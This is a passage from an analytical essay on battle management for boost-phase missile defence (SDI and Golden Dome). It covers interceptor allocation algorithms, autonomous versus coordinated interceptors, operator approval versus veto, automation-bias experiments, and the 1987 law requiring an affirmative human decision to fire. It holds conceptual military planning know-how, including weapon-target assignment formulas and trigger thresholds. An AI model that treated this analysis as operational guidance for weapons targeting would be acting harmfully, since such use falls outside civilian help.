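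All targets count equally in this example, so the attacker strongly influences which of them survive. The defence gives up the places under the heaviest attack, which are probably the ones the attacker thinks are most important. Even when the defence gives the places different values, the result may surprise the people who set them. Suppose that place A has a value of 10 and faces four warheads, while B and C have values of 4 and 3 and face one warhead each. The defence has four interceptors with p = 0.8. If it uses all four to defend A, one at each warhead, it saves an expected value of 10 × 0.8⁴ = 4.1. If it gives up A and fires two interceptors at each of the other warheads, it saves 7 × 0.96 = 6.7. Software that maximises this total would give up A, the most valuable place, unless somebody raised A's value above 16.4. A commander who always wants A defended would do better to put that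 into the plan as a separate rule.

OTA thought that preferential defence mainly suited sites such as missile silos and command posts, which are numerous and each a single point. A city has many points to aim at, and protecting half of them would probably not save it from the blast and fire of explosions in the other half. Preferential defence also requires sensors that can distinguish warheads from decoys and predict where each warhead will land to within several kilometres. Warheads that could manoeuvre would defeat that prediction.

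In SDI's first planned system, the orbiting interceptors could not have used this tactic, because the missiles' targets would still have been unknown. They would have destroyed some warheads more or less at random. A list of places to defend would have affected only the ground-based interceptors that fired later.

### What the software has to work out during the battle

A plan can state rules, but it cannot list every possible battle. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten interceptors one-to-one with ten missiles, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair twenty with twenty. The possible pairs depend on where the satellites are when the attack starts. The software also has to determine which objects are warheads, which interceptors work, and which computers can take over from one the enemy has destroyed.

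Metler and colleagues expressed the problem as a sum that the software tries to make as large as possible. In a slightly simplified form, the expected value saved is

V = Σₖ wₖ × Πⱼ [1 − rⱼ(1 − p)^nⱼ]

where

- wₖ is the value of place k
- the product covers each object j that is heading for place k
- rⱼ is the probability that the object is a real warhead
- nⱼ is the number of interceptors that the defence fires at it.

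Because the formula is a product, a place survives only if no warhead gets through to it. An interceptor also adds less protection when its target may be a decoy. If a single object is heading for a place and is certainly a warhead, one interceptor with p = 0.8 raises the place's chance of survival from 0 to 80 percent. If the object has an even chance of being a decoy, the same interceptor raises it from 50 to 90 percent, which is half the gain.

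Software that assigns interceptors one at a time, each to wherever it adds the most value, might never start to defend a place if two warheads that are certainly real are heading for it. Stopping only one warhead adds nothing, because the other will destroy the place anyway, so the first interceptor is worthwhile only if a second is fired at the other warhead. Metler and colleagues therefore split the task between two algorithms. One proposes a set of places to defend, the other assigns interceptors to the objects heading for them, and they repeat these steps until time runs out.

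Trying every set of places would take far too long. Metler and colleagues tested a method on attacks with about 1,000 objects and 180 places. With 180 places there are 2¹⁸⁰ possible sets, a number with 55 digits. They expected a real battle might involve 100,000 objects and 10,000 weapons. Even a simpler form of the problem, with one warhead per target, is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer in a reasonable time once the numbers are large. The software therefore has to use a good answer that may not be the best.

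One of their methods, King-of-the-Hill, starts by trying to defend every place. It then drops the place that yields the least expected value per interceptor, reallocates the interceptors and repeats. In its basic form, it stops when dropping another place lowers the total expected value. In tests, the total sometimes dipped and then rose again, so the researchers let the method continue until the total fell below 90 percent of the best result so far.

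Another of their methods, genetic search, combines parts of earlier solutions with some random steps. Two runs on the same attack can therefore leave different places defended, and a few more seconds of computing may produce a better answer. Even operators who know every rule in the plan cannot always predict what the software will do. This remains an active field of research. In *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a 2018 dissertation for the US Air Force's graduate school, Kline was still looking for approximate methods fast enough for use in battle.

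The software may also have to change its method as the battle develops. Early on, the exact point where each warhead will land may be uncertain, so the software can treat the damage from each one separately. Later it can match warheads to places and use the full formula. If there is time to check each result, it can fire one interceptor at a time. Metler and colleagues left the choice of algorithm to a decision framework that takes its inputs from a separate program for assessing the situation. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987) has a similar arrangement. Somebody has to decide beforehand which conditions lead to which method, so those rules are also part of the plan.

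According to a battle management report for the SDI programme, described in The Christian Science Monitor in 1988, people would make some of the decisions about assigning weapons in the first system, and computers would eventually take over those decisions.

### Who writes and rehearses a plan

The Eastport Study Group thought the system's military users should develop the doctrine behind it. In 1985 the users had not yet stated what they needed, and the contractors seemed to be using the Fletcher study as their starting point by default. The group warned that unless the users stated their needs, the developers would work from their own assumptions and the users would have to live with the result. In a battle plan, for example, a programmer who needs a number to make the software run could end up deciding how many launches count as an attack.

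Responsibility is clearer in defence against shorter-range missiles and aircraft, where the area air defence commander for a theatre of operations allocates and coordinates the defences. *The Prototype Area Air Defense Commander Capability*, by Prosser, Dennehy and colleagues, described planning tools that their laboratory built for this officer. The tools were meant to let the commander draw up and carry out new plans quickly enough to keep up with frequent changes in information and battle conditions. A defence against intercontinental missiles could update its plans similarly during a crisis, but hardly during the boost phase.

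Officers would have to rehearse a plan mostly in simulation, since nobody can stage a full nuclear attack as a test. The Eastport Study Group wanted simulators at three levels of detail. The most detailed would model individual sensors and weapons and might run far slower than real time. Others would run in real time and connect to actual equipment, so that engineers could feed a simulated attack into a satellite in orbit and watch how its software responded. The least detailed would run much faster than real time and fight large numbers of battles, which planners need to compare one set of rules with another.

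The group also wanted several independent simulators rather than one central facility, so engineers could check them against each other. Comparing them would catch mistakes in a single simulator, but not a mistaken assumption they all share. In 1988 OTA wrote that nobody had yet attempted a simulation large enough to represent a full battle realistically.

Operators would need practice too. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) describes a Pilot Command Center, an experimental model of the defence's command post. Its first version was for studying how people would decide whether an attack was real, which course of action to select and which strategy to use for assigning weapons, among other things. By then the programme was treating plan selection as something to test with people as well as software.

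### Shared information or independent weapons

A commander's influence under the same plan can vary with where the computers are and what data they exchange. The SDI programme considered three main approaches.

The Fletcher study of 1983 used an ideal model in which every sensor and weapon has all the information relevant to its task. According to the Eastport Study Group, much of the discussion centred on a shared database with a track of every object. OTA described the design as one battle management program with a copy on each of many platforms. Sharing the tracks was already feasible, because the Fletcher study assumed 30,000 tracks of 200 bits each, or 6 million bits in total, and existing links could carry at least 10 million bits per second.

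Eastport called this design very centralised, while OTA listed it among designs whose battle managers communicate little. They may have been looking at different things, because copies with the same data and rules should reach the same answer without consulting each other, but they first have to obtain the same data.

This arrangement is the most convenient for a commander. If the commander orders the defence to protect command posts first, every copy can apply the order to the same picture of the battle, and the software can avoid sending interceptors from two satellites to the same target. But if the copies receive different data, they may assign interceptors to targets differently. The Fletcher study presented the model as an ideal and warned against using it as a design manual.

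The Eastport Study Group preferred small battle groups of sensors and weapons that could fight largely by themselves. It compared them to an army, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. A battle group might update its own tracks about every 10 milliseconds but send only a summary up the chain of command, which would refresh its overall picture about once a second. The study group reasoned that targets move slowly compared with radio signals, so coordination over longer distances can take longer. A satellite does not immediately need the details of a missile far out of its reach.

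The main objection to independent weapons is that they may fire at the same missile and leave others alone. In the panel's simulation of the boost phase, weapons that chose their targets using only local data needed about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones to destroy the same number of missiles. The panel thought the extra shots were worth accepting for software that is simpler and easier to test.

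The estimate was preliminary, and it probably does not hold for every battle. If perfect weapons all fired at the same time and each picked a missile at random, they would need about 22 percent more shots than coordinated weapons to destroy a third of the missiles, which is close to the panel's figure. To destroy 90 percent, they would need about 156 percent more, because most of the additional shots would go to missiles that another weapon was already attacking. Real weapons could do better by choosing the nearest missile or by checking which ones are still flying. Still, the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), which argued for SDI, went too far when it applied the 20 percent to a completely decentralised defence as a whole, because the panel had studied only the boost phase.

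Adding 20 percent more interceptors to the constellation of 5,500 that the American Physical Society estimated at $100 billion to $180 billion would cost another $20 billion to $36 billion. The Eastport Study Group expected designers to want to save such sums with cleverer software, and it advised them to resist because the result might be a cheaper system that didn't work.

Battle groups could still be controlled from above. The panel argued that the designers could make it as hard for one group to get permission to fire as for the entire system. A commander could also arm only some of the groups to match the size of the attack, which a single switch for the whole system would not allow. But satellites keep moving, so the satellites in each group change. An order to arm the defence over a certain region would have to apply to whichever satellites were passing over it.

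Some decisions would still have to come from higher up. To keep too many warheads from reaching one area in the terminal phase, the system has to compare the threat to all areas, and no single group has enough information to do this. In a typical design described by OTA, local battle managers would do the fighting, regional ones would resolve conflicts over weapons, and a global one would set the strategy and communicate with the human commanders. But an enemy who destroyed the few computers at the top could greatly weaken the defence.

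Brilliant Pebbles, which the programme adopted for its first system around 1990, would have made interceptors more independent. It would have placed several thousand of them in low orbit, each on a small satellite with its own sensors, guidance and battle management software. The Heritage Foundation wrote that they would have essentially complete autonomy. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization expected the switch to Brilliant Pebbles to cut the cost of the first system from $69 billion to about $55 billion, and presented autonomy as a way to keep more of the interceptors available.

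A ground control centre would have monitored the satellites and controlled their basic functions. Each satellite could have received instructions, so a commander could presumably have switched the constellation on or off, or sent it new parameters. After that, each interceptor would have chosen its own target. To change the plan mid-battle, a commander would have had to reach thousands of separate computers, and any that missed the message would have kept operating under the old rules.

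The commander would have had more influence over the other half of that system. Its ground-based interceptors were to attack warheads in the midcourse phase and would have received their targets from a command centre on the ground. The defence can predict where warheads will land during that phase, so a commander's list of places to defend could still have affected which of those places survived.

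## What operators select, and how well people choose under time pressure

A commander could still change only a few things after an attack had begun, including the list of places to defend. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) listed four points of intervention, which allow anywhere from hours to seconds.

### OTA's four points of intervention

| Decision | What the operator sees | What the operator can choose | Time available | OTA's view |
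|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert status | Processed surveillance data and information from outside the system | Peacetime status or a level of alert | Minutes or hours | Feasible |
| Release weapons | Reports of launches | Fire or hold | A few minutes at most in the boost phase, including detection | Feasible occasionally, at some cost |
| Switch to a back-up algorithm | Signs of a gross malfunction | Which back-up to run | Whatever the battle leaves | Rarely worth the trouble |
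| Choose terminal-phase tactics | Status reports on the earlier phases | One of several prepared tactics | Up to 20 to 30 minutes | Feasible before the phase begins |

Raising the alert status is the decision people are best suited to make, because they have time and can use information that the computers lack, such as news of a diplomatic crisis. During the battle, the computers would rely on data from the system's own sensors. But raising the alert also gives the software control of the battle, unless the designers add a separate step for weapons release.

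With that extra step, operators would have to watch the system continuously while it stayed on the highest alert, because a launch could come at any moment. In a crisis lasting weeks, someone would have to be ready day and night to decide within seconds. OTA thought that repeated approvals during the battle would reduce the system's effectiveness too much. A single approval might be workable when a new type of weapon joined the battle, though it would still reduce performance somewhat. OTA's example was a neutral particle beam, a weapon that fires a stream of fast atoms, which might first come into use in the midcourse phase.

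OTA was most doubtful about letting operators switch algorithms. Existing systems rarely allow it, because people cannot interpret the situation in time and software that can change its method in the middle of a calculation is hard to write. Switching could save the battle if the enemy had badly deceived the system and an operator quickly recognised the symptoms, the cause and the remedy. But an operator who misread the situation might replace an algorithm that was working.

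Choosing tactics for the terminal phase is more promising, but it requires a console that shows the state of the battle, accepts orders and confirms that the system has received them. Such a console needs more software and, if parts of the system are in orbit, a fast and secure link to them. OTA concluded that the defence would probably operate "almost completely automatically" once people had put it on alert.

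In *Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3*, a panel that advised the SDI programme (Balko, Albini and colleagues, 1988) accepted that people cannot process large amounts of data quickly. But it doubted that anyone could program computers for every contingency, and thought a very limited human role might prove unsatisfactory. The panel wanted people to set the broad strategy and to override the software when an attack went beyond what the software's designers had planned for.

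The two views are partly compatible, since OTA was mostly concerned with decisions during the battle and the panel with overall direction. They conflict over the override, because an operator has to notice that the attack is outside the software's limits before using it, and OTA expected operators to notice only gross failures. Balko and colleagues themselves found that designers had no rigorous basis for dividing the work between people and computers, partly because they had no model of human performance that they could combine with their models of the sensors and weapons.

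The programme's early plans were a compromise between automation and human control. A report by the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, described in The Christian Science Monitor, proposed a semi-automatic first system in which people would make some weapon assignments. The association judged that a team of officers could not run the many parts of a strategic defence, because there would be too much information and uncertainty and too little time. The assignments left to people were therefore probably not single shots in the boost phase. People might instead have decided, for example, which group of interceptors should cover which region.

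Ford Aerospace, which hoped for SDI contracts, was spending its own money on a prototype battle management centre in Colorado. Dale Seastrom, who managed the company's SDI work, told The Christian Science Monitor that he knew of almost no work on how people would control the system. The company wanted to find out what information a decision-maker needs, how to display it, whether a person could switch on the defence in time for the boost phase, and whether people had any role in selecting weapons. In 1989, the Heritage Foundation said that people should order the battle to begin and computers should choose the targets and time the shots.

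### Selecting a plan, setting a parameter and vetoing

A commander who selects a plan sets many rules at once without reviewing each one. This is quick, but the commander must already know the plans well.

Setting a parameter changes only one value within a plan, but its effects can be harder to predict. In the earlier example of preferential defence, the software left the most valuable place on the list undefended until somebody raised that place's value from 10 to more than 16.4. Few people could work out that threshold at a console during an attack.

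An operator with a veto judges an action the software has already chosen. The operator can use the veto to stop a mistaken shot, but not to choose a better one.

Some orders combine a plan and its parameters. In an appendix to the report by Balko and colleagues, the consultant Frank Albini proposed simple "control switches" for operators. One would tell the system to engage missiles over region z if their paths threatened region w. That order is a small battle plan with z and w as its parameters. A commander could prepare it in a crisis and leave the software to apply it.

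Software can either need an operator's approval before it fires or fire unless the operator vetoes the shot. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call the first arrangement "management by consent" and the second "management by exception". These arrangements are also known as having a human in the loop and on the loop, respectively. They differ most when the operator runs out of time, because the software then fires only under the veto arrangement.

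Suppose that the operators can finish checking 60 percent of the shots that the software recommends, and that they judge nine out of ten of those correctly. The results would be:

| Arrangement | Justified shots fired | Mistaken shots fired |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 54% | 6% |
| Veto | 94% | 46% |

If operators must approve each shot, the 40 percent that nobody has finished checking are never fired, but if operators can only veto shots, all of those are fired. The figures are invented, and they assume that people check equally carefully under both arrangements. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a justified shot or to fire an unjustified one. A veto tends to suit a defence against nuclear warheads, because each justified shot that isn't fired may lead to the destruction of a city. There is much more reason to require approval when a defence operates among airliners.

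If operators had time to check every shot, 90 percent of the justified shots and 10 percent of the mistaken ones would go ahead under both arrangements. But Patriot crews have about 15 seconds to veto a shot in automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues consider this too short to sort out false targets and identify friendly aircraft.

### Twenty-eight seconds at a console

The SDI timeline left the commander 28 seconds, from 30 to 58 seconds after the first launch. Imagine a console that offers three plans for that time:

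- *Limited attack*: fire two interceptors at each missile and keep most of the stock in reserve.
- *Mass attack*: fire one interceptor at each missile, starting with those that carry the most warheads, and keep almost nothing back.
- *Attack on the satellites*: fight as in a mass attack, but hold half the interceptors to protect the defence's own satellites.

The commander can also set the number of launches that must occur before the software may fire (one, two, four or eight) and choose whether the list of places to defend puts cities, missile silos or command posts first.

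The time might go as follows.

| Seconds after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | The satellites register the first missiles and send a picture to the ground. |
| 33 | The screen shows five missiles. It highlights *Limited attack*, because a rule recommends that plan for fewer than ten. |
| 33–43 | The commander asks whether a second satellite sees the missiles and whether any country has announced a launch. An officer answers yes to the first question and no to the second. |
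| 43 | The count reaches 14, and the highlight moves to *Mass attack*. |
| 43–53 | The commander decides that the attack is real, selects *Mass attack*, leaves the threshold at four launches and confirms the order. |
| 53–58 | The order reaches the satellites, which check their interceptors and launch them. |

The estimate for the delay at the start comes from Albini, who calculated that a detailed sensor image might need up to 2.5 seconds to pass through three communication links. A short order would take about half a second to cover the same distance. I assumed a few seconds for the interceptor checks, which leaves the commander 20 seconds.

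The console offers 36 combinations of plan, threshold and list of places (3 × 4 × 3). A commander has little more than half a second for each, which is too little time to compare them. The choice of list can wait, because it affects only the ground-based interceptors that fire later, but that still leaves 12 combinations of plan and threshold.

People must make many other choices before the launch. Somebody must already have raised the alert status, given the commander authority to fire, and cleared any peaceful rockets. Officers must have written and rehearsed the three plans, including the number of interceptors per missile and the size of the reserve. Somebody must also have set the recommendation to change at ten missiles and decided what the software does if nobody has pressed anything by 53 seconds.

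In this example, the right plan follows almost directly from the number of missiles, which the software already has. The commander contributes most by judging whether the launches are an attack at all. Waiting also has some value, because a commander who confirmed *Limited attack* at 40 seconds would have held back most of the interceptors just before the attack turned out to be much larger.

### Experiments on supervising machines

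The closest evidence on such decisions comes from simpler tasks, some of them much slower. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, with new targets appearing every two or four minutes. The operators gave the missiles high-level instructions but did not steer them. Their performance and their grasp of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, regardless of how often targets appeared. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

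These numbers suggest that a person can supervise only a limited number of weapons one by one, even when the manual work is removed. They are not a limit for missile defence, where one order can cover hundreds of interceptors. A prepared plan avoids the problem by giving the operator one decision for the whole group.

Time pressure also makes it harder to follow a good rule. In a 1991 experiment by Moray and others, which Cummings and colleagues summarise, people had to schedule several tasks. When time became short enough, even those given the best scheduling rule could not apply it and fell back on much poorer shortcuts. In a later study, operators of several drones saw predictions of when they would be busy. They tried to improve an uncertain future schedule and neglected problems that were certain and immediate. A commander who sees a display of expected losses might similarly spend the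 20 seconds adjusting reserves for a second wave that may never come.

A different risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer errors with a reliable automated aid than without one. But when the aid missed an event or recommended the wrong action, their error rate rose significantly, even though they had reliable information that contradicted the aid.

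Two studies from 2026 measured the effect with time limits close to those at the imagined console. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

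In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Only about half of the trials came with wrong advice, so the risk was about twice as high when the AI was wrong, at an estimated 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public in the study's statistical model.

The difference may come from military training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot establish this because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public, who came from nine countries. The cadets were also students rather than experienced crews.

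Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even when the advice agreed with it. Only half of the trials had correct advice, so taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected good advice about nine times out of ten and that distrust was a much bigger problem than excessive trust.

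The other study tested experts in their own field. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 percent, it led them to move a sample from the right side to the wrong side of a 25 percent threshold that matters for genetic testing. It corrected a wrong placement in only 29 cases. An aid can therefore improve the average estimate and still make decisions worse near a threshold, where a small shift changes the decision. A trigger rule that depends on a launch count has the same weakness.

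There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect of time pressure on how often they happen. The average error in these reversals was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. The experts also relied more on the AI overall under time pressure, with their average rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). More experienced experts relied on it less.

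In both experiments, a person had to enter the final answer, which is closer to approval than to a veto. Neither experiment compared the two. A veto could let more mistakes through, because anyone still thinking when time ran out would count as having agreed.

Missile defence crews may also be more vulnerable than these results suggest. The cadets could check the easier aircraft against a guide, and the pathologists could look at the cells themselves, but a commander who sees 14 tracks on a screen has no independent view of the missiles. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen only correct recommendations in hundreds of drills may therefore be badly prepared for a wrong one. Exercises could counter this by including some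 wrong recommendations.

### The US Army's testbed

In the early 1990s, the US Army paid for a testbed that researchers could have used to study these questions in air defence. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) describes the testbed, a simulator that ran on an ordinary personal computer and used "rule-based supervisory control". Operators would direct the defence through "if this happens, do that" rules and watch how well the rules worked.

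In an earlier version of the idea, operators wrote and rewrote the rules during the battle. Hawley thought they should have a complete set of rules beforehand. They would assign some to the computer, keep the others for themselves, and set the parameters to suit the local situation. If the defence went badly, they could change a parameter or give the computer more of the work. They would write new rules only in quiet periods between battles.

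The operators could also choose different degrees of automation for different tasks or groups of aircraft. For example, they might identify some aircraft themselves and let the computer handle the engagement once they had decided that an aircraft was hostile. This would keep human judgement where it is most useful. But Hawley noted that an aid that takes over tasks also creates new ones, because somebody has to set it up and switch it on and off. In a boost-phase battle, operators would have to do nearly all of this work before the launch.

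The researchers finished a first prototype in January 1993. They planned to train people on a simplified air defence game for two or three days and then test how they worked with different degrees of automation. The Army's contract ended for lack of money before the experiments began, so the testbed produced a detailed design for how people would supervise rules but no evidence on how well they would do it.

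### Menu order, defaults and recommendations

Hawley also warned that pull-down menus would probably not work in real-time control, because operators would have no time to open and browse displays. If operators cannot browse the options, the order of those options on the screen matters a great deal.

A list of options contributed to an airline accident in December 1995 by putting a plausible but wrong option at the top. The crew of American Airlines flight 965 was behind schedule and had accepted an unfamiliar approach to Cali in Colombia. The captain typed the first letter of a navigation point into the flight computer and took the first option it offered, which was 132 miles from Cali, according to Cummings and colleagues. The aircraft turned off course. After the crew noticed and turned back, it hit a mountain, and only four people survived.

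A recommendation can have a similar effect even when people have more time. Cummings and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which airline pilots planned routes with a computer. When the computer offered a finished plan, the pilots tended to accept it even if it was significantly worse than the alternatives. Cummings also found automation bias in an experiment where an aid recommended a single way to redirect missiles to new targets.

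The way an adviser is described also affects how people respond to its recommendations. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the description said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when it said that the adviser was still being tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate. But a missile defence may pass thousands of simulated tests and still meet an attack that none of them included, so a general description such as "tested" could make operators too confident. A warning that the current attack lies outside the tested range would be more useful, if the software can recognise such attacks.

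Showing more information does not by itself solve the problem. Cummings and colleagues report early results from two displays for matching missiles to missions. Military users found that the detailed display gave them too much work. They found that the simpler graphical one, in which an algorithm narrowed the options, showed too little for them to understand the problem fully. In another study, operators preferred realistic three-dimensional icons but performed better with conventional flat symbols.

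A few precautions seem reasonable for a choice among three plans. Each plan could keep a fixed place on the screen, so that trained operators do not have to read a list that changes order. The screen could show the reason for a recommendation, for instance "14 launches, two satellites agree". The commander could also enter a judgement on whether the attack is real before seeing any recommendation, just as participants in the West Point experiment answered before they received advice. That might protect the commander's own judgement, but it would take several of the 20 seconds.

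It is harder to decide what the console should do by default if the commander doesn't select a plan. If it does nothing, a broken link or a moment's hesitation could leave the country undefended. If it starts the highlighted plan at 53 seconds unless somebody objects, the commander appears to be choosing among three plans but has only a 20-second veto over one of them. A middle course is to default to *Limited attack*, which would fire some interceptors and save the rest. Against a mass attack, however, most of the saved interceptors would be too late to hit missiles in the boost phase.

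## Who may activate the defence and set its degree of automation

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected the operators of a boost-phase defence to need their own authority to fire, because they might have no time to consult their superiors. The commander at the imagined console already had that authority when the first missile launched. In most military operations, an officer who sees signs of an attack reports them, superiors check the report, and whoever holds the authority to fire sends an order back down.

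Waiting for approval also means the defender needs more satellites. In the earlier example of a missile that burns for 180 seconds, an interceptor can reach 810 km if nobody pauses to decide. If the operators spend a minute getting the president's approval, the reach falls to 450 km and the defender needs 3.2 times as many satellites ((810 ÷ 450)² = 3.24). If approval takes two minutes, the reach falls to 90 km and the defender needs 81 times as many.

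A chain of authority can also fail when there is plenty of time. Gopalaswamy and Dant give the example of Joint Base Langley-Eustis, where drones flew overhead on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not tell their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act.

### Where the permission to fire can come from

The president can give the permission at the time of the attack, a commander can give it if the president has delegated that authority in a crisis, or it can come with the highest alert status.

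According to The Christian Science Monitor, SDI officials in 1988 were considering requiring politicians to approve firing in peacetime but allowing the president to delegate that authority to the system's military commander in periods of high tension. Researchers were not sure how the peacetime approval would work.

Requiring the president's approval keeps the decision with an elected leader, who may know things the commander doesn't, such as what another government has just said in private. But the president would always have to be within reach of a secure line and able to judge an unfamiliar display in seconds. A surprise strike on the country's leaders, which Golden Dome's first stage has to deter, would also target the president, whose approval would be needed to activate the defence.

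If the president delegates the authority to a commander in advance, nobody has to call the president, but a person still judges whether the launches are an attack. The president can also limit the authority, for instance to 24 hours and to missiles from one country. The main weakness is that somebody has to foresee the crisis in time for the president to delegate.

If the highest alert status includes permission to fire, the defence can respond to a launch without further human action. Whoever raises the alert permits a battle at any time until someone lowers it, so the risk of a mistaken battle grows with the length of the alert. Suppose the trigger rule misclassifies one harmless launch in 10,000 as an attack. The United States had to assess about 500 launches a year in the 1980s, so a two-week alert would include about 19 of them and carry a 0.2 percent chance of a mistaken battle. Staying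 on the highest alert all year would raise the chance to about 5 percent.

President Dwight Eisenhower gave such authority in advance in 1956, when he authorised the use of nuclear weapons for air defence so that commanders could attack Soviet bombers without first asking him. An interceptor that destroys a missile by ramming it is much less dangerous than a nuclear explosion over North America, so in that respect delegation should be easier to accept now. But Eisenhower's commanders would have been firing at aircraft over or near their own country, whereas a boost-phase interceptor attacks a rocket that has just left another country's territory, and that country might treat a mistake as an act of war.

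Bombers also took hours to arrive, and an officer still had to judge that an aircraft was hostile. *The Hour That Worked* (2026), a commentary by Burak Oktenli for the London defence institute RUSI, describes pre-delegation in the strict sense as giving a commander on the spot advance discretion to use certain weapons within set rules. The officer's role fits that meaning, but a trigger rule that opens fire at the fourth launch goes further because it leaves no one any discretion.

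Oktenli argues for making the hard decisions early. Before American bombers attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, planners had settled which bombs to use and how many to drop on each site, with full information and no time pressure. That is a good reason to write a battle plan in advance, but a weaker one for giving permission to fire in advance. A trigger rule has to recognise an attack that nobody has yet seen, whereas the bombers attacked a few fixed sites that analysts had watched for years. Even then, the president still decided whether to strike.

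Oktenli also wants a definite point at which someone confirms that the data behind a decision are still correct. A later American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab because, according to preliminary findings, the targeting data were about nine years old. Battle plans could go out of date too, since they rely on lists of launch sites, cleared rockets and places to defend. A natural time to check these lists would be when someone raises the alert.

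### The 1987 law

Critics of SDI had long objected that the defence would have to react so fast that computers would control it without human reason. Congress responded in late 1987 with a little-noticed amendment to the defence authorization bill. The Christian Science Monitor reported that congressional aides called it "PTL", for "people that launch". Abrahamson, the head of SDI, wrote to Senator Dale Bumpers that "man will make the final engagement decision" and that the amendment did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans.

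The amendment became section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987). The section covers command and control systems for strategic defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase. Federal agencies may not plan, fund or otherwise support developing such a system if it would let the defence start directing fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority."

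The law is almost certainly still in force. The Government Publishing Office's compilation, generated in February 2025, prints section 224 as current and marks section 222 of the same act as repealed. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also lists section 224, as a note rather than a numbered section, which doesn't affect its legal force. The note describes the ban in the past tense, but it also describes section 223 that way, and the compilation prints section 223 as current.

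Congress kept the ban in December 2024, when it repealed at least ten older missile defence provisions and moved many of their subjects to new sections of the Code. One of the repealed provisions was also numbered 224, but it came from a 2002 law and dealt with reports on flight tests. A later act could still have changed the ban. The compromise defence bill for 2026 added a requirement to maintain "a next-generation missile defense shield", as Payload reported, but this does not conflict with the duty to let a person decide when the shield fires.

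The law also seems to cover part of Golden Dome. The heading of section 224 mentions SDI, but the rule applies to any strategic defence in the boost or post-boost phase. Lamb notes that Golden Dome's founding order calls for a space-based system to intercept intercontinental missiles in the boost phase. An early Space Force request to industry included both boost-phase interceptors and fire-control software, according to the Arms Control Association. The companies are competing for prizes and may spend their own money first, but the prizes are federal funding.

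Neither the wording of section 224 nor later legislation suggests that Congress was thinking only of the SDI programme of its day. In December 2017, Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop a space-based layer that could provide boost-phase defence, including a test bed for its fire control, and did not exempt that layer from section 224.

However, the law does not apply to the midcourse or terminal phase, so much of Golden Dome is exempt, including the existing ground-based interceptors and defences against cruise missiles. An interceptor that can attack both rising missiles and coasting warheads would need a human decision only to attack the rising missiles.

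The rule is less clear for satellites that defend themselves. OTA thought that the Soviet Union could probably adapt existing ballistic missiles to carry nuclear warheads straight up at the defence's satellites. If such a missile counts as a ballistic missile threat, the software needs a person's decision before firing on it during its boost phase, even when the satellite is about to be destroyed. Otherwise, the software is allowed to fire by itself at a rocket that looks much like one aimed at a city.

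The law also restricts what agencies develop rather than how commanders fight, so a president who switched an existing defence to fully automatic fire during a war would not obviously break it. But an agency that paid for a system with such a switch might already have broken it, because the ban applies to any system that "would permit" the defence to open fire without a human decision.

### Which human choices would satisfy the law

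Congress did not define "affirmative human decision" or "an appropriate level of authority". The second phrase could mean the president or a duty officer. The first has to be applied to four arrangements that a prepared plan makes possible:

| What people do | What starts the firing | Does it satisfy section 224? |
|---|---|---|
| Select and confirm a plan after the sensors report launches | The commander's order | Almost certainly |
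| In a crisis, order the software to attack any missile from one region for the next six hours | A launch that fits the order | Arguably |
| Raise the alert status, after which a trigger rule applies | The fourth launch | Probably not |
| Let the software start the recommended plan unless somebody objects | The end of a countdown | Almost certainly not |

Selecting a plan after a launch should satisfy the law, which concerns the decision to start firing and does not require a person to approve each target or shot. A commander who confirms *Mass attack* at 53 seconds has made an affirmative decision, even if the software chooses everything that happens next. Staying silent while a countdown runs out does not count as an affirmative decision.

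The argument over alert status is more evenly balanced. A defender of the automatic design could say that the person who raises the alert knows the software will fire at the fourth launch, and therefore decides that it should. But if switching on a weapon were enough to count as that decision, the law would forbid almost nothing, because somebody has to switch on every weapon.

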